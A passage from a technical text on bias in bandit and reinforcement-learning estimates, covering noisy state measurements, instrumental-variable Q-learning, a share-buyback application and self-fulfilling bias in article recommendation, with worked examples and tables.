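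Refitting supplies some of the missing variation because each round uses a different θ_pol. In the example, the first two rounds give θ* + β/0.25 = 0.65 and θ* + β/0.65 = 0.404. Solving these equations gives θ* = 0.25 and β = 0.1. A platform that pooled both rounds and included S² would therefore find the true value without a lottery. Pooling fails if anything else changed between the rounds, such as the number of restaurants per user. Randomising within each round avoids that problem.

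The lottery can be small, but a smaller one has to run for longer. Suppose ordinary noise has a standard deviation of 100 and the platform wants a standard error of 0.01. Randomly moving the bonus up or down by 10 takes about 100 observations, and moving it by 1 takes about 10,000. Near the best bonus, the larger lottery costs 50 per observation and the smaller one 0.5, so both cost 5,000 in total.

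The cancellation works for any noise that depends only on the state, even if the platform doesn't know its form. Action-centred bandit algorithms rely on this (see the section on article recommendation).

Knowing θ* is not enough to set the bonus when bonuses bring in users, because a higher bonus then also raises next month's βS². A platform that maximises long-run recorded reward will therefore pay more for growth. It should do so if βS² is a real gain, such as the value of having more restaurants, but not if βS² is an accounting error, and the platform can't tell which it is from θ*.

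### States recorded with error

So far the platform has counted its users correctly. Many systems have only an estimate of the state they respond to. For example, an app that prompts people to exercise might use a prediction of how stressed they are. Suppose the outcome is y = θ*s + v, but the app records x = s + e, where the error e has mean zero and is unrelated to s and v. Replacing s with x − e gives

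y = θ*x + (v − θ*e)

The noise contains −θ*e and the regressor contains e, so their covariance is −θ*Var(e). By the OLS limit formula, the estimate approaches

θ* − θ*Var(e)/(Var(s) + Var(e)) = θ* × Var(s)/(Var(s) + Var(e))

If θ* = 2, the true state has variance 4, and the error has variance 1, then the factor is 0.8 and the estimate approaches 1.6. Statisticians call this shrinkage attenuation. Fujita and Hattori (2026), in *When AI Generates Covariates*, derive the same factor for experiments that randomise the action, and warn of bias beyond attenuation when actions adapt to the state.

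Attenuation doesn't always lead to worse decisions. An app that sees only x has to predict y from x, and the best slope for that is 1.6. This slope may no longer be the best if the population or the sensor changes. For example, if the state of later users has variance 1 instead of 4, the best slope falls to 1, while θ* is still 2.

As with any endogenous regressor, error in one feature also affects the coefficients of the others. Suppose two features each have variance 1 and have a correlation of 0.5. Only the first affects the outcome, with a coefficient of 1. If the app measures the first with an error of variance 1, the estimated coefficients approach 0.43 and 0.29, so the second feature also appears to affect the outcome.

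*Online Learning in Bandits with Predicted Context* (Guo, Xu and Murphy, 2024) gives an example in which such distortion leads to bad decisions. The state has two features. One action earns the first feature's value and the other earns minus that value, so the right choice depends only on the first feature's sign. The measurement error shifts both features by 90% of the first feature's value, up or down at random, so it never changes that sign. Even so, the regret of two standard bandit algorithms grew in proportion to time over 10,000 rounds.

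With random actions, least squares would give the two features weights of 0.69 and −0.31 for the first action, instead of 1 and 0. A policy that used those weights would choose wrongly in a quarter of rounds. But only eight readings can occur in this example, and a learner that kept a separate average reward for each reading and action would learn to choose correctly without any correction for error. The example is therefore evidence against fitting a linear model to noisy readings, but it doesn't show that acting on those readings is a mistake. Guo and colleagues want the true coefficients because they do not assume the states follow a stable distribution, so a rule learned from past readings might not apply to later ones.

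### When the policy acts on the noisy reading

If the analyst knows the error variance, the standard correction subtracts it from the denominator:

Cov(x, y) / (Var(x) − Var(e))

In the one-feature example, the corrected estimate is 8/(5 − 1) = 2, the true value. The correction assumes the errors in the sample are typical. But to estimate the effect of a state under one action, the analyst uses only the rounds with that action. If the app sends prompts mainly when the stress reading is high, the rounds with prompts contain too many positive errors.

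Guo and colleagues show the effect with a policy that doesn't learn. The true state is always 1, the measurement error is uniform between −2 and 2, and the coefficient for action 0 is −1. The policy chooses action 0 with probability 1/3 when the measured state is above a threshold and 2/3 otherwise. In their simulations, the standard correction converged to a different value for each threshold. The calculated limits are −1.00, −1.17 and −1.53 for thresholds of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, and the first matches the true coefficient only by coincidence.

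Their remedy also weights each round by one over the probability of the chosen action, as is usual for adaptive data. The weighted rounds then resemble rounds in which the action was chosen without looking at the reading, so subtracting the error variance works again. Both steps are necessary. In the example, weighting without the subtraction gives −0.43, and the two together give −1 at every threshold.

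An algorithm called MEB (measurement error bandit) uses this estimator. After a warm-up period, MEB usually picks the action that looks best under the corrected estimates, but picks the other with some probability. Its total regret over T rounds grows no faster than about T^(2/3), so with a thousand times as many rounds, the bound on average regret per round falls to about a tenth. If both MEB and the policy it is compared with must keep exploring at a fixed rate, the bound on total regret improves to about √T.

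These guarantees require readings that are right on average and errors too small to change which action is best when the coefficients are known. Without the second condition, no algorithm can avoid a constant loss per round. In an example from Guo and colleagues, the state is 0.2 or −0.2, the reading has the wrong sign 40% of the time, and even a policy that knows the coefficients loses 0.16 per round on average. *Better Measurement or Larger Samples?* (2026) similarly derives a bound for policies that use an estimate of a hidden trait. Part of the bound shrinks as the sample grows, but another part, proportional to the error in the estimate, does not.

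### Tests with an exercise app

Guo and colleagues tested MEB on artificial data and in a simulator based on HeartSteps, a 42-day trial of an app that could suggest physical activity up to five times a day. The simulated app received a noisy measure of treatment burden, which rises with recent suggestions. They compared MEB with the standard correction ("naive"), a linear version of UCB, and Thompson sampling, which draws coefficients at random from their current posterior distribution and picks the best action for that draw. The table shows average regret per round for some of their settings, over 50,000 rounds of artificial data and 2,500 rounds of HeartSteps.

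| Data | Reward noise variance | State error variance | Thompson sampling | UCB | Naive | MEB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.769 | 0.721 | 0.392 | 0.205 |
| HeartSteps | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.309 | 0.316 | 0.087 | 0.085 |
| HeartSteps | 5.0 | 0.1 | 1.030 | 0.743 | 1.173 | 0.831 |
| HeartSteps | 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.321 | 0.918 | 1.322 | 1.458 |
| HeartSteps | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.585 | 2.415 | 1.436 | 1.577 |

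MEB did much better than the uncorrected algorithms when rewards were not very noisy. But at a reward noise variance of about 5, as in the real trial, MEB was never the best of the four algorithms. Guo and colleagues attribute UCB's two wins to negligible error in the state, but the table contradicts this, since UCB's lead over MEB was larger at an error variance of 1.0 than at 0.1. A likelier explanation is that the correction reduces bias but makes the estimates more variable, and with only 2,500 rounds of noisy rewards, the added variability outweighs the reduction in bias. A participant in the trial had only about 210 decision points, so an app that learned separately for each person would have even less data.

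### Confidence intervals and policies that don't settle

*Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (Guo and Xu, 2026) extends the weighting method to confidence intervals. These intervals are valid only if the policy's choice probabilities converge, which may not happen when the model is wrong.

In one example, LinUCB chooses between two arms whose average rewards are 1/2 and 1/12 regardless of the state, which is either −4 or 1. The algorithm fits a line through the origin for each arm. Such a line can't match a constant nonzero reward, so its slope depends on how often each state occurs when the algorithm picks that arm, which in turn depends on the slope. Across 2,500 runs of 10,000 rounds each, the slope settled near one of two values, depending on chance in the early rounds. Each value persists because the choices it leads to produce data that give the same slope again.

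Guo and Xu also prove that the estimates do not converge if the refitting map has no fixed point. They prove this for ridge regression, which is least squares with a small penalty on large coefficients, and for a policy that changes smoothly with the estimate and gives every action some chance of being chosen. The platform with β = −0.02 has no fixed point either, but its estimates break down for the simpler reason that it stops paying bonuses.

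Policies whose choice probabilities change only gradually with the estimates are more likely to settle. In a HeartSteps simulation, Guo and Xu estimated how accumulated suggestions change the effect of sending another one. Their 95% intervals contained the true value in 94.6% to 95.1% of 2,000 runs, depending on which of four policies collected the data. Under their theory, all four policies should settle, so the result doesn't show that the intervals would work with LinUCB.

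### When the error variance is unknown

Both methods need the variance of the measurement error, which in health applications might come from a pilot study. They can overcorrect if the value used is too large. In the one-feature example, an analyst who believed the error variance was 2 instead of 1 would calculate 8/(5 − 2) = 2.67, which is further from the true value of 2 than the uncorrected 1.6.

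Liu and Ghassami (2026), in *Treatment Policy Design in the Presence of Measurement Error*, study how to choose treatments without knowing how the state is mismeasured. In their setting, the true state is a category, such as the severity of a disease, and the data contain an imperfect version of it, such as the category a doctor assigned. They prove that the data don't determine the effect of treatment when the true category also influences who gets treated, so they derive upper and lower bounds on the effect. Treatment helps on average if both bounds are above zero, but if the range includes zero, the data aren't enough to decide whether to treat.

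With a second reading of the same state, the analyst doesn't need to know the error variance. Suppose the app takes two readings with independent errors but gives the policy only the first. The analyst can then regress the outcome on the second reading, using the first as an instrument. The policy's choices depend on the error in the first reading but not on the error in the second, so the instrument remains uncorrelated with the noise even among rounds with the same action. In Guo and colleagues' threshold example, this gives −1 at every threshold, without weights.

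## Instrumental variables in reinforcement learning: a simulation and corporate share buybacks

The last section ended with a second reading of a state, used as an instrument in a regression that an analyst runs after the data are in. A reinforcement-learning program instead updates its estimates while it acts, and its actions change the states it faces later. Li and colleagues build instruments into two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, Q-learning and actor-critic. They test both in a simulation and apply the Q-learning version to companies that buy back their own shares.

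### Q-learning as a regression

Q-learning estimates a number Q(s, a) for each state s and action a. This is the total reward from taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards, with each period's reward counting γ times as much as the previous period's, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The best action in any state is the one with the highest Q.

When there are too many states for a table, the program approximates Q by φ(s, a)′θ, a weighted sum of features. For the delivery platform, Li and colleagues use the features 1, s, a, sa, s² and a². After each period the program has seen a state S, an action A, a recorded reward R and the next state. It adds R to γ times the highest Q it currently estimates for the next state, calls the sum Y, and adjusts the weights:

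θ ← θ + α (Y − φ(S, A)′θ) φ(S, A)

The step size α shrinks over time. If Y is higher than the program predicted, the weights change so that the prediction for S and A rises.

Writing X for φ(S, A), the weights stop moving on average when

E[(Y − X′θ)X] = 0

This condition also defines OLS, where it makes the residuals uncorrelated with the regressors. In Q-learning, however, Y depends on θ through the value of the next state. When γ = 0, Y no longer depends on θ, and Q-learning is OLS computed one observation at a time.

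If the recorded reward contains noise ε, the condition gains a term E[εX]. When the average noise depends on the state and action, this term isn't zero, and the program learns to maximise recorded reward. For example, with γ = 0 and gaming of βA², as in the flexible model of the platform that randomised its bonuses, the weight on a² is too high by β.

*Linear Least-Squares Algorithms for Temporal Difference Learning* (Bradtke and Barto, 1996) introduced instruments to this kind of learning earlier, for a different reason. It estimates the value of each state under a fixed policy, which is the expected reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. The correct regressor is therefore the current features minus γ times the expected next features. The data contain only the next state that occurred, so the observed regressor contains an error and OLS is biased, as with a noisy sensor.

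Suppose there are two states, worth 0 and 2, and each is equally likely to come next. With γ = 0.9, the rewards must be −0.9 and 1.1. If the only feature is the state's value, the correct weight is 1, but OLS gives 0.55 when it regresses the reward on the current feature minus γ times the next one. Bradtke and Barto use the current feature as an instrument, which gives 1 because that feature is uncorrelated with the unpredictable part of the next state's value.

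Q-learning also multiplies its updates by the current features, so it avoids this error. But Bradtke and Barto assume that rewards are right on average. When the reward noise depends on the current state and action, the current features are correlated with it, so the program needs another instrument.

### Adding the instrument

IV-Q-learning runs the two stages of 2SLS side by side. The program observes a vector of instruments Z and keeps a matrix Γ that predicts the features from them. After each period it makes two updates:

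Γ ← Γ + α₁ (φ(S, A) − ΓZ) Z′

θ ← θ + α₂ (Y − φ(S, A)′θ) ΓZ

The first line is the first stage, in which the program compares the actual features with the fitted ones, ΓZ, and corrects Γ. The second line is the Q-learning update, except that the weights move in the direction of the fitted features instead of the actual ones. The prediction error in brackets still uses the actual features. In the limit the noise contributes E[εΓZ], which is zero if the instruments are uncorrelated with the noise.

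Li and colleagues analyse Q-learning with data collected by a fixed policy, whereas actor-critic changes the policy as it learns. One part, the critic, estimates Q for the current policy, so Y includes the value of the next action taken instead of the value of the best one available. The other part, the actor, shifts the policy towards actions with high estimated Q. In IV-actor-critic, the instruments change only the critic's update.

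Li and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, both algorithms converge to the right answer and their error can shrink like 1/√T over T periods. For IV-Q-learning, the conditions rule out a γ close to 1 unless the instruments are strong and the policy that collects the data is already close to the best one. IV-actor-critic has no such limit on γ, but its critic must learn sufficiently faster than its actor.

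### What the instruments must satisfy

Estimation requires at least as many instruments as features, and together the instruments must move each feature separately from the others. The instruments must also be uncorrelated with the reward noise, so a feature that meets this condition can be its own instrument.

In sequential decisions, an instrument must also satisfy what Li and colleagues call transition irrelevance, which means that it may affect the next state only through the current state and action. Suppose a platform raises its bonus by 10 in rainy months, and the higher bonus brings in 2 thousand users by the next month. If rain also brings in 3 thousand users directly, a comparison of rainy and dry months attributes all 5 thousand to the bonus, and the program overestimates the future value of bonuses.

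Liao, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Instrumental Variable Value Iteration for Causal Offline Reinforcement Learning*, rely on the same restriction for a different problem. In their model the rewards are known, but something hidden affects both the action and the next state. Their example is the choice of hospital for a birth. Doctors may send a mother to a hospital with advanced neonatal care because of risks that are missing from the records and also affect the baby's health. The instrument is the extra travel time to such a hospital, which they argue affects the baby's health only through the choice of hospital. The amount of data that guarantees a good policy grows with the inverse fourth power of the instrument's strength, so an instrument half as strong may need sixteen times the data.

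Li and colleagues suggest using earlier states and actions as instruments when the shocks to the state are independent over time. These satisfy transition irrelevance, but they may not satisfy the condition on noise. For example, if the bonus follows the number of users, last month's bonus predicts this month's bonus, and therefore this month's gaming. Older values are also weaker instruments. In one setting of the simulation below, the correlation between the state and its value three periods earlier is only about 0.14.

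Li and colleagues' noise condition requires εZ to average zero for every given state and action. Because their instruments include a constant, this would imply that the rewards are already unbiased. Their derivation needs only that εZ average zero over the data as a whole. *Statistical Estimation of Confounded Linear MDPs* (2022), which uses a similar instrument, requires the noise to average zero for each value of the instrument, which still allows the rewards to be biased.

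### The platform example has no valid instrument

Li and colleagues motivate their algorithms with rider gaming, where the noise averages βA² and a² is also one of the features. No instruments can work in this case, because they would have to be correlated with A² to move that feature and uncorrelated with βA² to be valid.

If the platform ran IV-Q-learning anyway, with instruments that moved the bonus at random, it would still overestimate the weight on a² by β. When bonuses don't affect future users, it would pay the same bonus as the platform that randomised and fitted a flexible model, so it would do worse than if it had kept refitting the simple model.

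A platform that knows the cost of its bonus can estimate θ* using a method that Li and colleagues don't describe. It can drop a² from the features, add the cost back to the recorded reward, hold the bonus fixed while the number of users varies, and use the number of users as the instrument. With θ* = 0.25, β = 0.5 and a bonus of 25, the average recorded benefit is 812.5 for 80 thousand users and 1,062.5 for 120 thousand. Dividing the difference of 250 by the difference of 1,000 in SA gives 0.25. Gaming cancels because the bonus is the same in both cases. The method fails if users add to the reward directly, as in the last section, or if gaming depends on the number of users.

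### The simulation

The simulation avoids the conflict by changing the noise. The action is the sum of two random parts, A₁ and A₂. A₁ varies around the policy's choice for the current state and A₂ varies around zero, each with a variance of 0.08. The noise is 0.8A₂² plus an unrelated error, so A₁ affects the action but not the noise. The instruments are A₁, SA₁ and A₁², along with 1, S and S², which serve as their own instruments.

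A real-world counterpart might be a two-part pay scheme in which riders can manipulate only one part. For example, a platform might pay for distance, which it measures by satellite, and for punctuality, which riders report themselves.

In the simulation, the true reward for taking action A in state S is SA − A², and the next state is 0.5 + 0.4S + 0.2A plus a shock. The best action is roughly 0.05 + 0.53S when the discount factor γ is 0.85, and roughly 0.06 + 0.53S when γ is 0.95. The average action in state S is 0.6S under the "easy" starting policy and 0.8S under the "hard" one. Li and colleagues compare their algorithms with 2SLS-IPW, which estimates the reward function by two-stage least squares (2SLS) and then evaluates other policies by reweighting the recorded sequences.

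The table shows errors in the chosen action at s = 1, from runs of 10,000 periods. Root-mean-square error (RMSE) measures the typical size of an error. Coverage is the share of runs in which a 95% confidence interval contained the best action, given as a range across s = 0.5, 1 and 1.5.

| γ | Starting policy | Method | Bias | RMSE | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | Easy | IV-Q-learning | −0.001 | 0.017 | 98–99% |
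| 0.85 | Easy | IV-actor-critic | −0.003 | 0.026 | 91–97% |
| 0.85 | Easy | 2SLS-IPW | −0.022 | 0.080 | 65–77% |
| 0.85 | Hard | IV-Q-learning | 0.004 | 0.037 | 94–97% |
| 0.85 | Hard | IV-actor-critic | 0.001 | 0.026 | 93–97% |
| 0.85 | Hard | 2SLS-IPW | −0.001 | 0.092 | 71–98% |
| 0.95 | Easy | IV-Q-learning | 0.015 | 0.050 | 93–94% |
| 0.95 | Easy | IV-actor-critic | 0.006 | 0.068 | 96–97% |
| 0.95 | Easy | 2SLS-IPW | −0.034 | 0.082 | 84–93% |
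| 0.95 | Hard | IV-Q-learning | 0.050 | 0.116 | 65–74% |
| 0.95 | Hard | IV-actor-critic | 0.018 | 0.071 | 95–97% |
| 0.95 | Hard | 2SLS-IPW | −0.021 | 0.103 | 83–100% |

IV-actor-critic does well throughout. IV-Q-learning does well except in the hardest setting, where its intervals miss the best action in roughly three runs out of ten instead of one in twenty, and its typical error is about a fifth of the best action. That setting combines a γ close to 1 with a policy far from the best one, which is risky according to the theory. Li and colleagues also rescaled IV-Q-learning's updates with a matrix estimated in advance. Without this rescaling, the algorithm needed about 400,000 periods to converge. The reweighting method does poorly because its weights multiply probability ratios over many periods, so a few sequences can dominate the average.

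All three methods use instruments, and Li and colleagues report no results for ordinary Q-learning or actor-critic, so the table doesn't show how much the instruments help. Their parameters are enough, though, to calculate where ordinary Q-learning would end up.

When the action differs from the policy's average choice by d, on average half of the difference comes from A₂. The average noise, given the state and action, is therefore 0.2d² plus a constant. Ordinary Q-learning would maximise the true reward plus this average noise. The next table compares the resulting long-run errors with the RMSE of IV-Q-learning at s = 0.5, 1 and 1.5.

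| γ | Starting policy | Ordinary Q-learning, long-run error | IV-Q-learning, RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | Easy | 0.003, −0.006, −0.015 | 0.018, 0.017, 0.036 |
| 0.85 | Hard | −0.018, −0.051, −0.085 | 0.049, 0.037, 0.037 |
| 0.95 | Easy | 0.007, −0.002, −0.010 | 0.047, 0.050, 0.063 |
| 0.95 | Hard | −0.014, −0.046, −0.079 | 0.109, 0.116, 0.108 |

In every setting except the hard policy at γ = 0.85, the bias that the instruments remove is smaller than the error that remains. This comparison isn't like for like, because ordinary Q-learning would also have sampling error.

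Actor-critic has no bias to remove here. A₂ has the same variance under every policy, so every policy collects the same average noise, 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.064 per period. This constant doesn't change the direction the actor moves, so ordinary actor-critic should approach the same policy as IV-actor-critic. The good results for IV-actor-critic show that adding instruments does little harm, but they aren't evidence that it corrects a bias. A stronger test would let the policy also set the size of the part that riders can game.

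### Share buybacks

A company that buys back its own shares has fewer shares outstanding, which usually raises its earnings per share (EPS). *The Real Effects of Share Repurchases* (Almeida, Fos and Kronlund, 2015) gives the example of a company with a billion shares that is about to report EPS of $2.99 when analysts forecast $3.00. If it spends $600 million on shares at $60 each, its EPS is $3.01, even after the interest it loses on the cash.

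Some companies buy back shares to meet earnings-per-share (EPS) forecasts. Almeida and colleagues compared companies that would have narrowly missed the forecast without a buyback with those that would have narrowly met it. The probability of a buyback large enough to add a cent to EPS was about 3.5% in the first group and below 1.5% in the second. Because it is largely luck whether a company falls a cent above or below the forecast, they used the near-miss as an instrument for buybacks.

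Li and colleagues adopt this instrument. Their state is EPS, and their action is the buyback amount as a fraction of the company's market value. Their recorded reward is the abnormal return, meaning the change in the share price beyond the market's change, over five days around the earnings announcement. They set γ to 0.95. They compare each company in their treatment group with a similar company in the same industry. The sample has 5,666 buybacks by 1,195 American companies from 1996 to 2020.

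The policy that IV-Q-learning computes hardly depends on EPS. Its buybacks average 3.4% of market value (median 3.3%), compared with 1.5% (median 0.9%) for actual buybacks. A company that followed this policy every quarter would spend about 14% of its market value on buybacks each year.

The instrument is poorly suited to finding an optimum. At a given level of EPS, a yes-or-no instrument allows one comparison, between companies with and without a near-miss. That can show whether larger buybacks raise returns on average, but an optimum depends on how the effect changes as buybacks get larger. The algorithm has to infer that change from differences between companies with high and low EPS, and from the assumption that the curve is quadratic.

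Li and colleagues report a first-stage F-statistic of 12.19, slightly above the customary threshold of 10 for weak instruments. But they computed it from a one-period linear model of the buyback decision, so it doesn't measure how well the instrument identifies the curve. Almeida and colleagues, with a much larger sample, report F-statistics above 100. Most buybacks may also be too small to lift EPS to a target the company would otherwise narrowly miss. Griffin and Lont found in *Share Buybacks and Earnings Management* that the average EPS-raising buyback added only 0.2 cents to quarterly EPS, and that fewer than 15% of the companies making one gained more than a cent.

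The sample is also a problem. Li and colleagues define their treatment group as companies that met the forecast only because of a buyback, so all of them had a near-miss. An instrument has to vary, so the sample must also include buybacks without a near-miss, but Li and colleagues don't explain how they measured the reward for those. Because the sample contains only buybacks, it leaves out companies that nearly missed and bought nothing. A company that bought shares without a near-miss probably had another reason, such as a low share price, and that reason may affect its returns.

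### Whether near-misses affect returns directly

Almeida and colleagues' method assumes that nothing else affecting the outcome changes abruptly at the line between missing and meeting the forecast. This is plausible for their main outcomes, investment and employment over the following year, and companies on either side of the line looked much alike beforehand. It is less plausible for Li and colleagues' outcome, the share price's reaction to the earnings announcement, because investors react to whether the company met the forecast.

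Almeida and colleagues measured that reaction over three days, holding constant the size of the surprise and whether the company bought back shares. Compared with companies that would have matched the forecast exactly, those slightly above it gained 0.23 percentage points and those slightly below it lost 0.34. Companies that turned a miss into a beat with a buyback gained the same 0.23 as those that beat the forecast without one.

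A near-miss therefore affects the return directly unless the company buys enough shares to hide it. This biases the estimated effect of buybacks by the near-miss's direct effect on returns divided by its effect on buybacks. In Almeida and colleagues' sample, near-misses raised buybacks by about 0.3% of assets. If they also directly lowered returns by 0.57 points, the gap in returns between a small beat and a small miss, then a buyback of 1% of assets would appear to lower returns by about 2 points even if it had no effect.

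In Li and colleagues' sample, the error could go the other way. Their treatment group consists of companies that avoided missing a forecast. If some of the comparison companies missed theirs, the estimated effect of buybacks includes the market's reward for meeting a forecast. Doubling the buyback wouldn't double that reward, so a smooth curve fitted to such data could easily put the optimum too high.

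Even an instrument with no direct effect on returns would not remove one error. A buyback raises reported EPS, and the share price may rise in response even though the company is worth no more. The buyback itself causes this noise, as the bonus causes gaming, so the noise is present whatever prompted the buyback. Almeida and colleagues found that buybacks made to meet forecasts led companies to cut capital spending by about 10%, employment by 5% and research spending by 3% over the next year. Profitability did not fall on average, so the cuts may have done little harm, but a five-day return is a poor measure of that harm.

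### Reading the gap as reinforcement bias

Li and colleagues call the gap between actual and computed buybacks R-bias, but they don't show that companies choose buybacks by refitting a policy to biased rewards. A company might buy back less than 3.4% because it is short of cash or prefers to pay dividends, and Li and colleagues mention taxes and managers' private incentives as other influences on buybacks. They find that companies with more previous buyback announcements came closer to the computed policy, but the regression explains only about 1% of the variation in the size of the gap.

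The gap also fits their model badly. In the model, the platform settles at 1/(1 − β) times the best action. Actual buybacks averaged 0.44 times the computed optimum, which would require β to be about −1.27. Gaming makes β positive and leads to too much of the action, but these companies appear to buy back too little. Refitting to the newest data would also never settle with β below −1. This is only a rough check, because buybacks don't follow the platform's equations.

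Running ordinary Q-learning on the same buybacks would be more informative. If the instrument were valid, the difference between the two computed policies would measure the effect of biased rewards. To find how much of that effect came from refitting, Li and colleagues would also need to know how companies revised their buybacks in response to earlier returns.

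## Article recommendation: noise in user features that spreads to the choices

A buyback changes a company's later earnings, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of refitting. Recommending an article is simpler because it doesn't affect who visits the site next. Li, Luo and Zhang (2021) study this case as a contextual bandit in *Dynamic Selection in Algorithmic Decision-making*. In their example, a news site records each reader's age but not how much free time the reader has. Free time affects how much people read and is related to age, so a regression of reading on age has omitted-variable bias.

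The site also uses age to decide what to recommend, so its estimate determines which readers it collects data on.

### A safe article and a risky one

Suppose the site has two articles. The safe one earns a known average reward c, whatever the reader's age. The risky one earns αv on average, where v is age on a scale from 0 to 1 and α is unknown. Whichever article the site picks, the recorded reward also contains noise ε, which includes the effect of free time. If α were known, the site would recommend the risky article to readers with v above c/α.

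The site estimates α by regressing reward on age among the readers who got the risky article. If the estimate settles at α̂, those are the readers with v above c/α̂. By the OLS limit formula, their data give an estimate of

α + Cov(v, ε | v > c/α̂) / Var(v | v > c/α̂)

where the bars mean that both moments cover only readers above the cutoff. In the long run this has to equal α̂, so α̂ is a fixed point. Li and colleagues call the gap between α̂ and α self-fulfilling bias, because the estimate selects the readers whose data confirm it. Li, Luo and Zhang, in *Self-fulfilling Bandits*, a set of slides on the same work, give the name only to what is left of this gap after subtracting the OLS bias for all readers.

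Selection matters only if the average noise is a curved function of age. If the function is a straight line, the ratio is the same above every cutoff, and the site has only the ordinary OLS bias. Free time probably curves with age, since students and pensioners tend to have more than parents of young children.

### Three long-run estimates from the same readers

In Li and colleagues' numerical example, c is 1, α is 15, and readers are spread evenly between v = 0 and v = 1. The average noise rises from about −14 for the youngest readers to about 5 near v = 0.4, then falls to about −2 near v = 0.9. A regression on all readers would give a slope of 17. With the coefficients from their appendix, the refitting map works out as

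g(α̂) = 17 − 80/α̂ + 100/α̂²

Solving g(α̂) = α̂ gives the fixed points 2, 5 and 10, none of which is the true value. A site that started at 15 would get 12.1 from its first large batch of data and then drift down to 10.

When the estimate is 2, the site recommends the risky article only to readers with v above 0.5. Among those readers the noise mostly falls with age, which lowers the slope from 15 to 2. The table shows the average reward per reader for each estimate, along with the slope of g, which determines whether the estimate is stable.

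| Estimate | Who gets the risky article | Slope of g | Average reward | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | v above 0.5 | −5 | 6.13 | 1.41 |
| 5 | v above 0.2 | 1.6 | 7.40 | 0.13 |
| 10 | v above 0.1 | 0.6 | 7.53 | 0.01 |
| 15 (truth) | v above 0.067 | not a fixed point | 7.53 | 0 |

With an estimate of 2, the site loses 1.41 of a possible 7.53 per reader, or 19%, for as long as it operates. An estimate of 10 is a third too low, but the loss is only about 0.1%. The site then makes the wrong choice only for readers with v between 0.067 and 0.1, who would get almost as much from either article.

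Li and colleagues simulated 500 runs of a greedy policy, which always picks the article that looks best and updates its estimate after each reader. Most runs ended near 2 or 10. Few stayed near 5 because the slope there is above 1, which pushes estimates away. At 2 the slope is −5, so a site that refitted only to its newest batch would swing away from 2 as well. Starting from 4, its estimates would be 3.25, 1.85, 2.96, 1.38 and 11.4 before settling at 10. The greedy policy pools all its data, which damps the swings and keeps its estimate at 2, so discarding old data would help in this example.

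Two sites with the same readers can therefore end up with different policies because of chance in their early data. Li and colleagues suggest that this might help explain why similar companies perform differently for long periods. They also prove that some pattern of noise can produce any number of fixed points, at any values above c. But they chose the noise in the example to produce fixed points at 2, 5 and 10, and that noise varies more with age than the reward from the risky article does. The example shows that severe self-fulfilling bias is possible, but not how common it is.

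### Why running 2SLS separately for each arm fails

If an instrument were available, the obvious correction would be to use 2SLS instead of OLS on each article's data. This doesn't work, because the choice of article has also become endogenous. To see this, let D be 1 when the site recommends the risky article and 0 otherwise. The reward is then

R = c + αvD − cD + ε

The site chooses D based on v, which is correlated with the noise, so D is correlated with the noise too. Li and colleagues call this endogeneity spillover. If the site chose D by tossing a coin, D would be unrelated to the noise, and only vD would be endogenous.

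To see the effect on 2SLS, suppose v is now the number of pages a reader has already viewed. A good mood raises both v and the reward by 1 from their averages, and a bad mood lowers both by 1. On randomly chosen days the site displays a banner that leads everyone to view two more pages. The banner is a valid instrument because it changes v and is unrelated to mood. The safe article earns 6 and the risky one earns 3v, so the site recommends the risky one to readers who have viewed more than two pages. The four combinations of mood and banner are equally common.

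| Banner | Mood ε | Pages viewed v | Article | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | −1 | 1 | Safe | 5 |
| No | +1 | 3 | Risky | 10 |
| Yes | −1 | 3 | Risky | 8 |
| Yes | +1 | 5 | Risky | 16 |

Among readers of the risky article, the average reward is 10 without the banner and 12 with it, and the average number of pages viewed is 3 without the banner and 4 with it. Dividing the change in reward by the change in pages gives a slope of 2, but the true slope is 3. The estimate is wrong because, without the banner, only readers in a good mood view enough pages to get the risky article. The banner is therefore related to mood among readers of the risky article, even though it is unrelated to mood among all readers.

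A joint regression avoids the problem by keeping every user. It subtracts the known reward of 6 from the safe article's row and sets vD to zero there. The average adjusted reward is then 4.5 without the banner and 12 with it, and the average vD is 1.5 without the banner and 4 with it. Dividing the difference in reward by the difference in vD gives 7.5/2.5 = 3, which is the true slope.

The joint regression generally needs one instrument for each combination of article and feature, so adding articles or features increases the number required, although features unrelated to the noise can reduce it. Li and colleagues create extra instruments from existing ones, for example by recording whether an instrument is above some threshold. This requires the noise to average zero at every value of the original instrument.

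### The three phases of IV-Greedy

Li and colleagues' algorithm, IV-Greedy, starts by choosing articles at random. After this phase, it runs 2SLS separately for each article, which is safe because the choices so far don't depend on the readers.

In the second phase, the algorithm recommends whichever article looks best under those estimates, without updating them. It can then use the data from this nearly correct policy to learn how the instruments relate to the features and choices. If this phase is too short, one unlucky batch of data can make an article look so bad that the algorithm never recommends it again. Li and colleagues prove that when the phase has a fixed length, the probability of this permanent error doesn't go to zero, however many rounds follow.

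In the third phase, the algorithm keeps choosing the article it estimates to be best and updates its estimates after every reader, using joint 2SLS on all data since the end of the first phase. The lengths of the first two phases need to grow only in proportion to log T, where T is the total number of rounds. Total regret then also grows like log T, the slowest rate possible even without endogeneity. The proof requires that few readers are nearly indifferent between articles.

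A site also has to find an instrument. Li and colleagues suggest using promotions or the site's ranking in search advertisements, both of which change who visits. They call this ex-ante randomisation because it happens before the reader arrives, whereas exploration randomises the recommendation afterwards. Neither instrument seems likely to work for age. A promotion that attracts more pensioners also attracts people with more free time, so it is correlated with the noise. The numerical example has the same problem. Its noise is a function of v plus an unrelated error, so anything that shifts v will normally shift the noise. The approach is more plausible for features that a site can change directly, such as pages viewed.

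### The simulation

Li and colleagues tested IV-Greedy in 1,000 simulations, each with two arms and 20,000 rounds. One feature contains a shock that also enters the reward. The effect of this feature is 4 for the first arm and 2 for the second. IV-Greedy used 50 rounds for each of its first two phases.

They compared it with three alternatives. The first runs 2SLS separately for each arm. The second, OLS-UCB, runs OLS separately for each arm and adds a bonus for uncertainty when choosing an arm. The third, randomise-then-commit, estimates the effects by 2SLS from 50 random rounds and never updates them. The table shows the bias and standard deviation (SD) of the estimated effects, and how often a 95% confidence interval contained the true value.

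| Method | Arm | Bias | SD | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
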